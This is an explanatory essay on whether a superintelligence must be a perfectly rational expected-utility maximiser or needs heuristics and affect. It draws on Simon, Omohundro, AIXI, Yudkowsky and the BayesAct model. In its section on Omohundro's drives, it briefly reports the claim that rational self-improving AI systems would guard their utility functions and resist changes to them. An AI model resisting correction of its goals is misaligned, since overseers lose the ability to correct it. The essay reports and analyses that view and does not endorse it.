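# Must a superintelligence be a perfectly rational agent, or does it need heuristics and emotion?

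## The question and the ideas behind it

Decision theory, the study of how agents choose and ought to choose, describes an ideal agent that weighs every option by its likely results and always picks the best one. Humans fall well short of this ideal. Some people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) expect machines to come much closer, and expect a *superintelligence*, a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks, to come closest. Others think any capable agent needs things the ideal leaves out, such as heuristics (rules of thumb that save thinking) or something that serves the same function as emotion.

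In *Conservatives Overfit, Liberals Underfit*, Hoey and MacKinnon (2019) imagine an AI practitioner who objects that general intelligence doesn't need emotion. (The title refers to a speculation about political temperament that isn't relevant here.) The practitioner argues that a machine with enough memory and processing power could model its surroundings in full detail, reason explicitly about the consequences of each action, and choose accordingly. It would be an "econ", a nickname for the perfectly rational person of economics textbooks. Hoey and MacKinnon disagree, proposing that an artificial agent living among people also needs a much rougher way of representing the world, which records how things feel and omits most other details about them.

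They name nobody who holds the econ view, and the only work they cite for the word "superintelligence" is a 1983 magazine column by Douglas Hofstadter about "superrational thinkers". Other writers make the serious case for econs. A third view, which neither side of this exchange holds, is that every real agent has limits, and the best program for a limited machine may well mix quick shortcuts with slow deliberation (the idea behind *bounded optimality*), but nothing in this view requires emotion.

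### What an ideally rational agent does

The standard account of rational choice rests on *expected utility*: the value of each possible outcome of an action, weighted by its probability and added up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* illustrates it with a bet that either loses €10 or wins €20. Suppose a fair coin settles the bet, and suppose for now that the player values every euro equally, so that money can stand in for utility. The expected utility is ½ × (−10) + ½ × 20 = 5. If someone loads the coin so that the player wins only one time in three, it falls to ⅔ × (−10) + ⅓ × 20 = 0. The player should prefer the fair coin to the loaded one, and should prefer the fair coin to not playing. In general, for an option P that leads to outcomes x₁, x₂ and so on with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on,

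V(P) = Σ pᵢ · u(xᵢ),

where u gives the utility of each outcome. A *decision-theoretically rational agent* always takes the action with the highest expected utility given its beliefs. An agent has *coherent preferences* if they are consistent enough for a single function u to represent them.

The utility of an outcome can differ from the money involved. If the €10 is the player's fare home, losing it might have a utility of −30, and then the fair coin has an expected utility of −5 and the same ideal agent turns the bet down. An agent can also follow the formula without being selfish or even sensible, because the function u can reward the welfare of strangers or, in an example from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the number of sand grains counted on the island of Boracay. Hoey and MacKinnon, however, tend to treat rationality and self-interest as the same thing. In a *social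 dilemma*, where each party does better by not cooperating though all do better if all cooperate, they equate acting rationally with refusing to cooperate. That holds for an agent that cares only about its own payoff, but one whose utility function counts everybody's payoff may rationally cooperate.

Perfect rationality takes too much work. Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), wrote that "economic man" must be able to specify every outcome of every action, rank all the outcomes consistently, and attach a definite probability to each. Simon saw a "complete lack of evidence" that people do this in choices of any complexity, and he proposed simpler procedures that they might follow instead. For example, someone selling a house can set an acceptable price of $15,000 and take the first offer that reaches it, without working out the distribution of possible future offers.

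Simon also applied the idea to chess. He estimated that sixteen moves from the middle of a game, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. A machine that checked a billion variations a second would need about thirty million years to check them all, and chess is much simpler than a hospital or a market. By looking only for lines that led to a clearly won position, Simon cut the number he had to examine to fewer than 100 in each of two test positions. He named this field of study *bounded rationality*, meaning decision making under limits of time, memory, information and computing power.

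### Two representations of a doctor

Hoey and MacKinnon call the detailed kind of model *denotative*. It explicitly represents the things and events in a situation, and an agent uses it to reason about what will follow from each action. A *connotative* representation summarizes what things mean emotionally along a few dimensions, such as good or bad, strong or weak, and active or passive.

Suppose a patient sees a stranger in a white coat walk into the ward. A denotative representation might assign a probability of 0.7 to the stranger being a nurse and 0.3 to the stranger being a doctor. It might also include what each would be likely to do next, which drug the stranger is carrying, and the evidence on that drug's risks. Such a model has no natural stopping point. The connotative representation of "doctor" is three numbers: 2.7 for goodness, 3.0 for power and 0.2 for activity, on scales from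 −4.3 to +4.3. These are averages from a 2015 survey of 1,742 people in the United States, who rated a doctor as quite good, quite powerful and neither lively nor passive. They rated a nurse lower on power, at about 1.9.

The method behind these numbers goes back to the semantic differential, a general technique for measuring meaning that the psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues presented in *The Measurement of Meaning* (Osgood, Suci and Tannenbaum, 1967; first published in 1957). People rate a word on many scales that run between opposite adjectives, such as good and bad, strong and weak, or sweet and bitter. Osgood's group then used factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few underlying dimensions behind many correlated ratings. The same three dimensions appeared repeatedly, in dozens of cultures: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active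 or passive). Evaluation accounted for most of the variation. In *Denotative and connotative management of uncertainty*, Hoey, MacKinnon and Schröder (2021) trace their own distinction to this work, and through it to older debates in philosophy and linguistics about precise and associative meaning.

Summarizing something with three numbers discards almost all the information about it. Asked for something very good, a bit weak and very active, a person might think of dogs, smiley faces or children, and nobody could choose a drug dose on that basis. But the summary puts people and actions on the same scales. Harassing someone scores −3.0 for goodness and "doctor" scores 2.7, so a doctor harassing a patient creates a clash before anyone has reasoned about medicine or motives.

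The ratings are good evidence that people who share a language also share a rough map of sentiments, but showing that a machine needs such a map takes a further argument. Hoey and MacKinnon reserve the word "emotion" for the signals, such as facial expressions, by which agents show one another that a situation does or doesn't fit their sentiments. They set aside whether a machine would consciously feel anything. When they propose that artificial agents need affect (their general word for feeling and sentiment), they mean a kind of representation and a channel for sharing it.

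### Fast is not the same as emotional

The best-known way to divide up a mind is the *dual-process model*, which describes a fast, automatic process and a slow, deliberate one. The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West called these System 1 and System 2 in a 2000 article, and Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) made the labels famous. Readers often put emotion in System 1 and reason in System 2, which makes any evidence for mental shortcuts look like evidence for emotion.

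Hoey and colleagues, however, count habits, routines and social norms as denotative, such as stopping at a stop sign, eating dinner at six, or buying a share when its price is low. These are quick and take little thought, but they work by matching a rule to the facts of the situation and need no sentiment. Their connotative examples include a patient's tendency to defer to a doctor and the feeling that a person in a hooded sweatshirt is about to commit a crime. Hoey and MacKinnon point out that many dual-process theories describe both of their processes in denotative terms. Machine-learning researchers use the labels even more loosely, and often use "System 1" to mean just a neural network's pattern recognition.

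Feeling can also be slow. The connotative level in Hoey and MacKinnon's theory sits well above reflexes like flinching and includes reflective states, such as being happy for a lucky friend and a little sad at the same time. Speed and affect therefore vary separately, so Hoey and MacKinnon need to show both that a machine needs fast shortcuts and that some of those shortcuts have to be affective.

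### Three meanings of "must be rational"

The claim that a superintelligence must be a rational agent can mean at least three things, and arguments for one are often mistaken for arguments for another.

- **The internal reading.** The system computes expected utilities. Somewhere inside it are representations of outcomes, probabilities and values, and it combines them to choose.
- **The as-if reading.** The system's choices are those that an expected-utility maximiser would make, whatever goes on inside.
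- **The limit reading.** The system falls short of the ideal now, but approaches it as its resources grow.

A very simple machine can satisfy the as-if reading without satisfying the internal one. It is offered the earlier bet, with €10 to lose and €20 to win, but the bet is now settled by drawing a ball from an urn of twelve, and a black ball wins. The machine accepts if the urn holds more than four black balls. With four black balls the expected gain is exactly zero, as it was with the loaded coin. With five it is €2.50, and with three it is −€2.50. The machine therefore accepts every bet worth taking and refuses the rest, just as a maximiser would. Yet nothing inside it represents a euro, and it never multiplies a value by a probability.

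If the possible loss rises to €20, the bet with five black balls loses about €3.33 on average, but the machine still accepts it. A system is as-if rational only over some range of situations, and for a general-purpose system that range would have to be enormous. Perhaps only a system that actually calculates could cover it, but that is a further claim and needs its own support. The reverse can also happen. A chess program that computes expected values for the five moves it considers, but overlooks a better sixth, satisfies the internal reading and not the as-if one.

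Philosophers and economists have long debated a version of this question, mostly about people. Okasha (2016), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, contrasts a mentalistic interpretation, on which utilities and degrees of belief are psychologically real, with a behaviouristic one, on which they merely represent an agent's preferences. Philosophers tend to favour the first and economists the second. Okasha thinks the mentalistic interpretation is better for describing agents, but that a theory of how agents ought to choose needs the behaviouristic one. Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, moves closer to the economists' view, arguing that even people who want to explain choices by ordinary beliefs and desires should interpret preferences behaviourally.

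Hoey and MacKinnon's proposal is mainly about how an agent works internally. A proof that every capable agent will behave like a maximiser would not refute it, because an agent might make good choices partly by using a connotative summary. Their own model, BayesAct, combines such a summary with expected-utility calculation.

The imagined practitioner combines the limit reading with the internal reading, expecting that a machine given more resources will eventually do everything by explicit calculation. A puzzle from the statistician Leonard Savage, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows why a machine may never reach that ideal. Expected utility theory assumes that an agent knows all the logical consequences of what it knows. A person who has to bet on a remote digit of π would therefore have to compute it, even if the computing cost more than the prize. A faster machine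 can compute digits further out, but there are always more digits. Even unlimited computing power would not be enough to meet some demands. For example, an agent can't follow a policy of disbelieving every claim that the evidence logically contradicts unless it already sees every contradiction. A machine can still get closer and closer to the ideal in the cases that matter to it, and how much the remaining gap matters depends on what the machine has to deal with.

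The definition of superintelligence does not settle whether a superintelligence must be a perfectly rational agent. Bostrom takes intelligence to be roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and he allows that an agent could be superintelligent "without having full instrumental rationality in every domain".

### How far the 2019 claim reaches

Hoey and MacKinnon claim that an AI needs a connotative representation if it is to exist as a "general-purpose member of a socio-technical system", meaning a group or institution in which people and machines act together. They do not claim that every powerful AI needs one. The applications they have in mind are software agents that join volunteer programming projects and help the group stay together, and assistants that guide people who care for someone with dementia.

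Each part of the phrase narrows the claim. "General-purpose" excludes a system that only proves theorems or designs circuits, however far it surpasses human experts. "Member" excludes more, including Bostrom's sand counter, which could plan far better than any human and greatly influence a society without belonging to it. Such a machine would not refute Hoey and MacKinnon if it turned out to be a pure econ. A fully denotative system would count against them if people and other machines accepted it as one of their own and kept cooperating with it across the range of ordinary social situations.

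## The case that more computing makes agents more rational

Real researchers have expressed views similar to those of Hoey and MacKinnon's imagined practitioner. Parkes and Wellman (2015), in *Economic Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence*, describe AI researchers as trying to build "a synthetic homo economicus", the perfectly rational agent of economic theory. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) went beyond describing an aim, which could fail, and claimed that self-improving systems will converge on the kind of agent that John von Neumann put at the foundation of microeconomics.

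### Pressure from designers and from the machine itself

Omohundro expects the designers of important systems to want rationality from the start. His example in *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational* (2013) is Israel's Iron Dome missile defence. Each interception uses two $50,000 missiles, while incoming rockets may cost a few hundred dollars and often land harmlessly in fields. The control software has to weigh the expected harm from each rocket against the cost of stopping it. Suppose a rocket has a 1 in 10 chance of doing $2 million of damage, and interceptions work nine times out of ten. Firing then saves 0.9 × $200,000 = $180,000 on average and costs $100,000, so the system should fire. If the chance of damage is 1 in 50, firing saves $36,000 on average, so the system should not fire.

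A system whose choices fit no utility function will sometimes handle such trade-offs inconsistently. A missile battery of this kind might spend $100,000 to avert $36,000 of expected damage over one town and then decline to avert $180,000 over another, so its owners get less protection for their money. But the example suits Omohundro's case unusually well, because a missile battery has one job and its designers can estimate what success is worth. The designers of a companion for dementia patients might want consistency just as much but find it much harder to specify what the system should be consistent about.

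Omohundro also expects pressure toward rationality to come from the machine itself. He presented his paper *The Basic AI Drives* at a conference on artificial general intelligence in March 2008 and published the transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009). A system that pursues goals and can change its own software has a strong reason to look for improvements, since a better algorithm helps with every later decision. One possible improvement is to become less irrational. An agent with circular preferences among three cities, for example, could drive from one to the next forever without ending up better off by its own standards. Critics dispute that avoiding such traps requires a full expected-utility maximiser.

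Competitors already exploit some irrationality, as when traders take money from people who bet inconsistently or predators catch prey that behave foolishly. Omohundro notes that markets and evolution act only on weaknesses that some rival is currently exploiting. A machine that examines its own design could also look for weaknesses that nobody has found yet, and it would have an incentive to remove them all, "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources". *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) calls rational systems "a kind of attracting surface" among systems undergoing self-improvement. In this picture, repeated self-modification moves a system through the space of possible designs towards the rational ones.

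Omohundro also predicts what such a system would look like inside. Its future versions will modify themselves too, and a careless change could replace its goals with others, so it has reason to write its utility function down explicitly and protect it. This prediction concerns the internal reading of rationality, not just the as-if reading. He allows a few exceptions, such as a system that might delete parts of its utility function it never expects to use if storing the function takes up a lot of memory.

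### A formula for the rational action

Omohundro imagines an agent that lives for n steps. At each step it receives a sensation S and then takes an action A. The rational action at step t is

Aᴿₜ = argmax Σ U(S₁, …, Sₙ) · P(S₁, …, Sₙ | A₁, …, Aₜ, Aᴿₜ₊₁, …, Aᴿₙ).

U is the utility function, which scores a whole lifetime of sensations. P is the prior probability distribution, which gives the probability that the agent assigned at the outset to each lifetime of sensations, given a list of actions. The sum Σ runs over every way the remaining sensations could turn out, and "argmax" means picking the action Aₜ that makes the sum largest. The later actions are marked R because the agent assumes it will keep choosing rationally. To choose its current action, it therefore has to work out its best response to everything that might happen afterwards.

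The agent needs no separate rule for learning. The sensations up to step t have already happened, so the sum now includes only lifetimes that begin with them, and P gives more weight to futures that fit the past.

For example, suppose a lever costs one coin to pull, and an agent thinks there is a 40% chance that it always pays out two coins and a 60% chance that it never pays anything. A single pull has an expected value of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.2 coins, so an agent that looks one step ahead leaves the lever alone. If two pulls are available, an agent that looks two steps ahead can plan to pull once and pull again only if the lever pays. It would then gain two coins from a good lever and lose one to a bad lever, for an expected value of 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × (−1) = +0.2 coins, so it should pull. Looking one step further ahead reverses the decision because the first pull shows the agent whether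 a second is worthwhile.

### What another step of foresight costs

Omohundro says that a straightforward calculation looking n steps ahead, with S possible sensations and A possible actions, takes on the order of n × Sⁿ × Aⁿ operations. If there are ten of each, every further step multiplies the number of operations by about 100. Looking five steps ahead takes about 5 × 10¹⁰ operations and looking eight steps ahead takes about 8 × 10¹⁶, so a million times more computing adds roughly three steps. A supercomputer performing 10¹⁸ operations a second could look ten steps ahead in about 17 minutes, but looking twelve steps ahead would take it more than four months.

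Omohundro's slides for a later talk, *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*, put the capacity of the visible universe at 10¹²² operations. By his formula for the computation planning requires, that would be enough to plan 60 steps ahead, or one minute if each step lasted a second. This assumes only ten possible sensations. A camera with 500 pixels, each either black or white, has about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ possible images, so even a computer with that capacity could not complete one step by the straightforward method.

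Chess programmers have long had an alternative to the straightforward method, called alpha-beta pruning, which skips lines of play that can't affect the choice of move. In the best case, it reduces the number of positions a program must examine to about the square root of the original, which doubles the depth the program can reach with the same computing.

The agent can reduce the computation much further when it can see everything that matters. Suppose the ten sensations are the ten possible states of the world, and the present state is all the agent needs to know to predict the next one. It can then start at the last step, work out the value of each state, and move backwards one step at a time, without considering every history. With ten states, ten actions and ten possible next states, each step of foresight adds about 1,000 operations instead of multiplying the total by 100. Sixty steps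 take about 60,000 operations, which a phone can do in an instant.

That method has trouble with large worlds and hidden facts. A hospital ward with twenty people in it, each in one of ten moods, already has 10²⁰ states. The agent usually can't observe moods directly and must infer them from what people have said and done, so it again has to take the history into account. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) reviews results on planning in such partly hidden worlds. Nobody has an efficient general method for deciding even whether any plan beats a given expected value, and when the agent may look ahead without limit, no algorithm can solve the planning problem in every case. These results concern the hardest cases, and many particular problems are easier, but they suggest that extra computing will bring a machine close to the ideal much sooner in a board game than on a hospital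 ward.

### AIXI, the agent with no limits

The formula for the rational action doesn't specify where the agent's prior beliefs come from. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter filled that gap in 2000 with AIXI, a mathematical description of an agent that could, in theory, learn to act well in any environment that follows computable laws. Leike and Hutter present it as an answer to how one could solve AI with infinite computing power. Exhaustive search would then be enough for chess, but they point out that it is harder to say how an ideal agent would handle "driving a car, or babysitting your nephew".

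AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could produce. Its starting beliefs come from Solomonoff induction, a theory of ideal prediction in which each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. As evidence comes in, AIXI drops the programs that don't fit it, and it always takes the action with the highest expected total reward across those that remain. If a predictor that already knew the environment's true laws would make E errors, Solomonoff induction makes at most E plus a number that grows with the square root of E.

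No computer can run AIXI, because it would have to know what every program eventually outputs, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell whether a program will ever finish. For some quantities that no program can compute exactly, a program can still keep improving its guess and eventually settle near the right answer. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal of a perfect agent can guide practical research only if it can be approximated in this way, and they prove that AIXI, as Hutter usually defines it, cannot be.

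Ties are part of the trouble. If two actions are equally good, either will do, but it may be impossible to show with any finite amount of calculation that they are tied rather than very slightly different. The usual definition of value over an endless future causes a separate problem because it assumes that the agent survives forever.

Both problems can be solved. An agent that accepts any action within a small margin of the best doesn't need to detect ties, and a different definition of value deals with the endless future. An ordinary computer can approach the resulting agent, and in this precise sense a machine can get closer and closer to ideal rationality. But nobody running the program could tell how long to wait before its current answer was a good one.

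### The best design for the resources available

In slides for a talk, Omohundro (2011) wrote that full rationality takes too much computation, so real systems must often be irrational, "but not arbitrarily irrational". To make this precise, he imagined a perfectly rational designer who considers every program that fits within a machine's limits of time and memory, and installs the one whose behaviour has the highest expected utility. The designer maximises expected utility once, when choosing the program, and the machine itself may never maximise anything.

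The designer's choice of program depends on how much computing the machine has. With almost none, the best program takes the same action every time. In a corridor with food at the left end and an electric shock at the right, "always move left" is perfect. A little more computing allows stimulus-response, in which each sensation triggers a fixed action. An agent on a grid needs only a handful of such rules to reach food if it can sense whether it is left or right of the food and above or below it.

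Simple learning is next, and it helps when the designer doesn't know some fact about the world in advance. If two levers pay out at unknown rates, the best program tries both for a while and then sticks with the one that seems better. Omohundro then adds episodic memory, which stores particular past experiences, followed by deliberation, which is reasoning with detailed models. A designer who can't tell which of many complicated worlds a machine will face can give it compressed models of all of them, and the machine can unpack the right one.

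With still more computing, an agent benefits from reasoning about its own reasoning. Omohundro lists time management, delegation, curiosity and boredom among the uses of this *meta-reasoning*. A limited mind needs some signal, such as boredom, that a line of thought is no longer productive, though a mind with unlimited computing would not. The next stage is self-improvement, in which the system can model and redesign all of itself, and the final stage is full rationality.

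The computing required for the last stage depends on the task. The agent in the corridor needs none. Omohundro ranks tasks by the time and memory that the simplest optimal agent would need, which gives "sufficient resources" a definite meaning for each task. But some tasks may need more than the visible universe can supply. For those tasks, the claim that a machine with sufficient resources would be fully rational may not apply to any machine that could exist.

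In his 2013 account of the drives, Omohundro wrote that a sufficiently powerful system should aim to approximate the optimal rational behaviour "for its level of resources". Because this standard depends on the system's resources, the best program for a given machine might be full of habits and rules of thumb. It could also include a three-number summary of how people feel about doctors and nurses, if that were a good use of memory.

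It is also uncertain whether self-improving systems would reach even this more modest target. The 2011 slides list only as a conjecture the claim that self-improving minds converge on good approximations to the best rational mind for their resources. They list several other claims as theorems, including that rational systems will resist changes to their utility functions.

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, give a reason for doubt. Tom Everitt and colleagues had proved in 2016 that the option to self-modify does no harm to a perfect optimiser that judges every change by its current goals. Tětek and colleagues looked at agents that fall slightly short, and may choose an action worth up to ε less than the best one. Each step is worth between 0 and 1, and the agent cares about each later step only γ times as much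 as the one before. In the worst case, the agent's loss by step t, as measured from that step onwards, is

ε / γᵗ⁻¹,

up to a ceiling of 1/(1 − γ), which is everything there is to lose. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9 the ceiling is 10, so the agent's error starts at a thousandth of what is at stake. By step 67 it can have lost everything. The reason is that the agent discounts the future. Judged from the first step, a change to its own code that ruins everything from step 67 onwards costs slightly less than 0.01, which is within the error that this agent tolerates.

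Agents that optimise perfectly but have slightly wrong beliefs, goals or discount rates don't deteriorate over time in this way. This is a problem for Omohundro, because a shortage of computing leads agents to choose imperfectly, which is the flaw that can cause the deterioration. Tětek and colleagues stress that they analyse the worst case and that not every such agent would do so badly. They also assume that the agent can rewrite any part of itself at any time and that no human steps in to correct it. Still, their result means that a nearly rational agent won't necessarily become more rational.

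### Errors that people could spot

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, has defended a weaker claim that doesn't require a perfect agent. He calls an agent "efficient" relative to an observer if it makes no errors that the observer could systematically predict. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* applies this idea to both estimates and strategies. An agent is *epistemically* efficient if its estimates contain no such errors. For example, a superintelligence might not know exactly how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, but if people could predict that its estimate would be 10% too high, it could make the same prediction and correct the estimate. An agent is *instrumentally* efficient if its strategies always serve its preferences at least as well as the best strategy the observer can think of.

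Whether an agent counts as efficient depends on who it is compared with. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, an If Anyone Builds It online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, illustrates this with former world chess champion Magnus Carlsen. An amateur who thinks Carlsen has made a bad move should wonder what Carlsen has seen. Carlsen is efficient relative to most players, but not relative to the chess program Stockfish.

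Yudkowsky thinks companies fail the test. A company's share price often jumps when it fires its chief executive or corrects some other mistake that many traders had recognised for years. The mistake persisted because the traders had no way to profit from correcting it. This is also a useful check on Omohundro's argument, because companies have money, clever staff and rivals eager to exploit their weaknesses, and they still make errors that outsiders can see.

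Yudkowsky applies the same standard to coherence. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* grants that perfect coherence takes too much computation for any limited agent. Suppose someone asks an agent for the probability of a theorem, and later for the probability that the theorem and a helpful lemma are both true. The second answer should not be higher than the first, since two claims are never more likely to be true together than one of them is alone. But mentioning the lemma may show the agent how to prove the theorem, which may raise its second answer above the first. Yudkowsky claims only that people won't be able to predict any large lapse of this kind. If people can work out with little effort that a lapse is coming, the machine can too, and if the lapse does enough damage to matter, fixing it is worth the machine's effort.

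Yudkowsky lists several ways this could fail. Some inconsistencies might do no harm, and so never be worth removing. There might be something better than probability theory and decision theory that nobody has thought of. And someone might make a system powerful by running fixed algorithms on an enormous amount of hardware, while preventing it from redesigning itself. Such a system could be very capable and still predictably incoherent. The last exception matters most here because it separates computing power from coherence, which the practitioner treats as the same thing. In Yudkowsky's argument, a system becomes coherent when some process finds and removes its losing behaviours, and extra computing can help with that but isn't enough by itself.

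In a comment on the Arbital entry about efficiency, one reader objects that discussions of superintelligence usually concern systems smarter than humans in some ways, and that being smarter in every way is "not a necessary condition for almost anything" people worry about. An AI could transform an economy while still making some mistakes a child would notice.

An observer who knows that a system meets Yudkowsky's standard knows something about its results but very little about how it works inside. The standard is demanding in social life because almost everyone is an expert observer there. Most people can tell when a remark will hurt a friend or a request will offend a colleague. An efficient machine would have to foresee these reactions at least as well as people do, whether it used an explicit model of each person, a rough emotional map, or a mixture of the two.

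## The case that artificial agents need feelings as well as reasoning

Hoey and MacKinnon think a machine living among people would need the rough emotional map as well as the explicit model. Herbert Simon and the neurologist Antonio Damasio had already argued that emotion is useful to a limited mind, though each proposed a role for it that differs somewhat from its role in BayesAct.

### Emotion as an interruption

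In his 1967 paper *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, Simon responded to critics of early AI who complained that computer programs pursue one goal single-mindedly, while people have many motives at once and get hungry, angry or frightened while doing other things. He argued that a processor which does one thing at a time needs two extra mechanisms to survive in a world that keeps changing while it works. One ends work on a goal when the result is good enough, as when the house seller takes the first acceptable offer. The other runs in the background and interrupts the current task when something urgent comes up, such as a sudden noise, a bodily need or an alarming memory. Simon identified emotion with this second mechanism and the behaviour it sets off.

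This is a good argument for interrupts, but interrupts needn't involve much feeling. Every ordinary computer has them, so that it can respond to a keystroke during a long calculation. The need for them also comes from the processor's limited speed, so a machine fast enough to recheck all its concerns before every action could do without them.

Hoey and MacKinnon want emotion to work more gradually. As they read Simon, the agent first analyses a situation in explicit, or denotative, terms and then stores the results as habits and coping routines, which are also denotative. In BayesAct, a quick emotional impression comes first, and its influence grows smoothly as the future gets harder to predict. They contrast this with a robot-control model in which an "impulsive" response overrides the rational one only when uncertainty crosses a threshold. They regard that model as a descendant of Simon's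 interrupts, although its designers present it as a System 1 and System 2 account.

### Somatic markers and the Iowa gambling task

Damasio based his version of the argument on patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), he described patients who still did well on tests of intelligence and memory but made ruinous decisions about money, work and relationships. He proposed that healthy people learn *somatic markers*, bodily reactions that past results have attached to particular kinds of choice. A bad option produces a twinge before the person has worked out what is wrong with it. On this view, as Asghar and Hoey summarize it in *Intelligent Affect*, working memory and attention are too limited for pure calculation, so the markers narrow the options to a few promising actions.

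The best-known evidence comes from the Iowa gambling task, which Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues introduced in 1994. A player gets $2,000 in play money and turns over 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card in decks A and B pays $100, and every card in C and D pays $50. Some cards also carry penalties, which total $1,250 for every ten cards in A or B and $250 for every ten in C or D. On average, then, a player loses $25 a card from A and B and gains $25 a card from C and D. Healthy players drifted towards C and D, while patients with ventromedial damage kept going back to A and B.

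In *Deciding Advantageously Before Knowing the Advantageous Strategy* (1997), Bechara and colleagues also measured how much players' skin sweated and repeatedly asked them what they thought was going on. Before the ten healthy players could say that anything was wrong, they had started avoiding the bad decks and sweating when they were about to reach for one. Three of the ten never could explain the game but still played well. The six patients did not sweat before reaching for a bad deck. Three of them worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing them.

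Other experiments have weakened this case. Tiago Maia and James McClelland (2004) asked players more searching questions and found that they usually knew which decks were better at least as early as they started to play well, so the bodily response may not come before conscious knowledge. Ian Tomb and colleagues (2002) rearranged the payoffs so that the good decks had both the larger wins and the larger losses. Players then sweated more before choosing the good decks but still chose them, which suggests that sweating tracks the size of the stakes. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah (2005) noticed that, in the original card order, Deck B pays out eight times before its first penalty, so players have to unlearn an early preference for it. When Fellows and Farah changed the order to remove this problem, patients with ventromedial damage did about as well as healthy people, so the patients' original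 difficulty may have been with changing their minds.

Even if Damasio is right about people, the gambling task is weak evidence that machines need feelings. A short program would find the good decks by sampling each one and keeping a running average of the results. Somatic markers are useful when an agent has far too many options to average over, as Hoey and MacKinnon think it does when dealing with other people.

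### How BayesAct represents feeling

BayesAct builds on affect control theory, which the sociologist David Heise developed from Osgood's three dimensions of goodness, power and activity. The theory's dictionaries hold average ratings for a few thousand words. Asghar and Hoey give an example from an American survey of the early 2000s, in which professors score 1.7 for goodness, 1.8 for power and 0.5 for activity, and students score 1.8, 0.7 and 1.2. The raters saw students as about as nice as professors, but weaker and livelier. Japanese raters gave professors the same power as the Americans did but gave students less, so a machine would need the right dictionary for the people it lived with.

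In other surveys, people rate the same words inside small events, in which an actor does something to somebody. Researchers use these ratings to estimate equations that predict how an event changes the impression each party makes. For example, Hoey and colleagues consider a librarian who reprimands a bookworm. Out of context, a librarian scores 2.0 for goodness and a bookworm 1.6. The equations predict that the reprimand lowers these scores to −1.0 and −1.2, and makes the librarian seem stronger and much more active. The gap between the usual sentiment and the momentary impression is called *deflection*, and the theory's central claim is that people try to keep it low.

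They can do that by acting or by reinterpreting. The librarian could repair things by asking the bookworm's advice, which is the action the equations recommend. Or onlookers could decide that they had misjudged the pair, who were really a hot shot and a truant, labels that fit the new impressions well. The size of the deflection also predicts choices. Hoey and colleagues give the example of a student accused of cheating, in which the deflections don't depend on whether the student cheated. For a juror, convicting the student has a deflection of 1.7 and forgiving the student has 2.0, so convicting feels slightly more natural. For a sympathetic juror the figures are 2.4 and 1.6, so forgiving feels more natural. For somebody who thinks of themselves as the student's friend, they are 4.9 and 0.8.

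In this theory, emotion is the difference between the usual sentiment and the current impression, and it has a direction as well as a size. When one doctor talks down to another, the impression of the second doctor's power falls from 3.0 to about −0.1, and the equations predict a display of exasperation or indignation. The first doctor can infer from this display roughly what to restore, which makes it much more useful than a signal that only meant "something is wrong".

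Emotional signals also keep different agents' maps aligned. An agent's map could have every relation right but be upside down, with kindness at the bottom and cruelty at the top. The agent couldn't detect this from the map alone, but it could from other agents' smiles and frowns. Hoey and MacKinnon therefore treat emotional signals as evidence about the connotative state, alongside the ordinary evidence about the facts. They compare a shared map to a flashlight that picks out the same part of a complicated situation for everyone who has it.

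### One equation for facts and feelings

Affect control theory on its own works with single values. BayesAct replaces them with probabilities, so that an agent can be unsure both of what somebody is and of how they come across. Let x be a label, such as "nurse" or "doctor", and let y be a feeling, measured here on one dimension to keep things simple. The agent starts with a probability for each label, P(x), and a spread of likely feelings, P(y). The two combine as

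P′(x, y) ∝ P(x) · P(y) · exp(−(y − M(x))² / 2γ²).

M(x) is the average survey rating for the label. The last factor is a bell curve that peaks when the feeling matches the rating and falls as they move apart. Its width, γ, sets how loosely feelings and labels are linked. Hoey and MacKinnon call this link the *somatic transform* and present it as a general account of how affect and cognition relate in *Operationalizing the Relation Between Affect and Cognition With the Somatic Transform* (2021).

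If the feeling is itself a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, adding up over all possible feelings gives the agent's new belief about the label:

P′(x) ∝ P(x) · exp(−(M(x) − μ)² / 2(σ² + γ²)).

The stranger in the white coat has a 0.7 probability of being a nurse and 0.3 of being a doctor. On the power dimension, nurses score 1.9 and doctors 3.0. Suppose the stranger gives somebody an order, leaving an impression of power with mean 3.0 and standard deviation 0.5. If γ is 0.3, the exponential is 1 for "doctor" and about 0.17 for "nurse", so the impression favours "doctor" by about six to one. The probability that the stranger is a nurse drops from 0.7 to 0.28.

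The same calculation shows why feeling has more influence when the facts are uncertain. If the stranger's badge had already made the agent 99% sure that the stranger was a nurse, the six-to-one impression would only lower that to 94%. An agent with no idea either way would go from 50% to 14%. The model gives the impression the same six-to-one weight in both cases, rather than switching from reason to emotion. Like any evidence, the impression makes less difference when the agent is already nearly certain.

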